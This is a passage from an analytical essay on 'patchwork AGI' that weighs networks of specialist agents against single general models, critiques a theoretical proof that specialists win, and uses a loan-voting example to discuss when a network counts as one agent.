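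These experiments test teamwork more than patchwork AGI. In the study by Kim and colleagues, each team ran on a single model, so its members had the same knowledge and differed mainly in their assigned tasks. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in today's collectives is often superficial in this way, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. Each agent in a patchwork AGI would need abilities that the others lack. The models were also no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are more than a year old. A better test would compare a team of true specialists with the best general model at the same total cost.

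### The theoretical case for specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, try to prove that specialists will win. They start with what they call the Average Trap. Let $\theta_k$ be the best setting of the weights for task $k$, and $\alpha_k$ that task's share of the work. A single model that settles on the weights $\theta$ then has an extra loss of about

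$$\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,(\theta-\theta_k)^{\top} H_k\,(\theta-\theta_k)$$

where $H_k$ describes how steeply the loss on task $k$ rises as the weights move away from their best setting. The delivery-time model fell into this trap when it had only one weight for two towns.

The formula assumes that each task has a single best setting of the weights among nearby settings. A large network usually has many equally good settings for each task, and some may be good for several tasks. Once the delivery model had a second weight and the town as an input, one setting of its weights could work for every town.

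The next step in the proof concerns how quickly a learner improves with more examples. Suppose it takes $D$ numbers to describe a question fully, but questions of any one kind vary in only $d$ ways. With $N$ examples and $K$ specialists, and ignoring constants, Liao and colleagues estimate the errors as

$$\text{single model: } N^{-1/D} \qquad\qquad \text{specialists: } K\,N^{-1/d}$$

If $D$ is 20, $d$ is 2 and there are ten specialists and a million examples, the single model has an error of about 0.5 and the specialists have an error of 0.01.

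This comparison is unfair because it assumes that only the specialists benefit from the simplicity of each kind of question. A single program could store all million examples and answer each new question by finding the most similar example, without a router or being told what kind of question it faces. If questions about law look nothing like questions about proteins, the closest example to a legal question will nearly always be another legal question. The program would therefore improve with more examples at about the same rate as the specialists.

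Liao and colleagues themselves treat a mixture-of-experts model as a case of the routing in their proof, so a single model could have the same advantage. They also claim that there is a best number of agents, since too few don't specialise enough and too many are hard to route between. In their formula for the total error, however, both parts grow with the number of agents if $d$ stays the same, so the error would be lowest with one agent. To get any other answer, they would have to show how adding agents makes the hardest task simpler.

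Singer and Garzino Demo give a better reason for keeping systems separate, arguing that a varied group is slower to give up on an idea. For decades, researchers disagreed over whether excess acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and work on the bacterial theory nearly stopped. A few people carried on, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that bacteria were responsible. In a system that shared every lesson with all its copies at once, the mistaken study might have ended that work entirely. Developers could order some copies to pursue unpopular theories, but those copies would still share the blind spots from their common training.

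### When a network is one agent

A group can keep its internal differences and still act as one agent, as companies do. Tomašev et al. and Genewein et al. both draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who hold that a group can have beliefs and goals distinct from those of its members.

For example, suppose three agents vote on a loan application, and the bank approves a loan only if the applicant earns enough and the documents are genuine.

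| | Earns enough? | Documents genuine? | Approve the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each agent's judgments are consistent, a network that decided each question by a separate majority vote would find that the applicant met both conditions and still refuse the loan. To act consistently, the network needs a rule for the group as a whole, such as voting only on the two conditions and basing the loan decision on the results. Under that rule, the network would approve a loan that two of its three members would refuse.

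By this standard, the team that writes the financial report could be one agent, but only if it kept to its goal, resolved conflicts between its members' findings, and carried on when somebody replaced Agent C with a different document reader. A market is usually not an agent, because although its prices combine what many traders know, it has no goal that it adjusts its actions to reach. Tomašev and colleagues allow for both kinds of network, and describe AGI in the market version as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. Such a market could match people at every cognitive task without containing a single general agent. It might still count as AGI under definitions that mention only abilities, but not under one that requires an agent, such as Legg and Hutter's.

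### Whether a patchwork could be canonical

Patchwork AGI could still have a canonical form, because the form that general AIs share could itself be a network. Large hospitals in different countries have surgeons, radiologists, pharmacists and people who schedule beds, although no central authority designed them all. Similarly, if every network that became general ended up with an orchestrator, a searcher, a document reader and a programmer, that division of labour would be a canonical form.

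Shared protocols would also make networks more alike, but if a standard such as Agent2Agent became dominant only because it came early, the similarity would merely reflect lock-in.

The parts of a patchwork may be more alike than they look. All four agents in the financial example could be copies of one model, with different tools but the same blind spots. A world of monolithic AGIs could also be fragmented. Five companies might each build one model that does everything, and there might be lasting differences in how those models work. Genewein and colleagues think systems beyond AGI could be huge collectives of nearly identical members that continuously share knowledge, or very diverse specialists and generalists that organise themselves through something like a market.

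A patchwork of agents would lead to fragmentation only if its members differed in lasting ways and separate networks settled on different arrangements. Tomašev and colleagues expect many agents mainly because of price and tools, but neither gives much reason to expect lasting differences. A cheap model can be a smaller version of a general one, and an agent can change its tools in a moment. Private data and separate ownership are stronger reasons, because they can keep systems apart even when merging them would be easy.

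A patchwork could also be temporary, and Tomašev and colleagues claim only that AGI may initially take this form. Once a network of agents could do everything people do, a developer could record the agents at work, with their owners' permission, and train a single model on the recordings.
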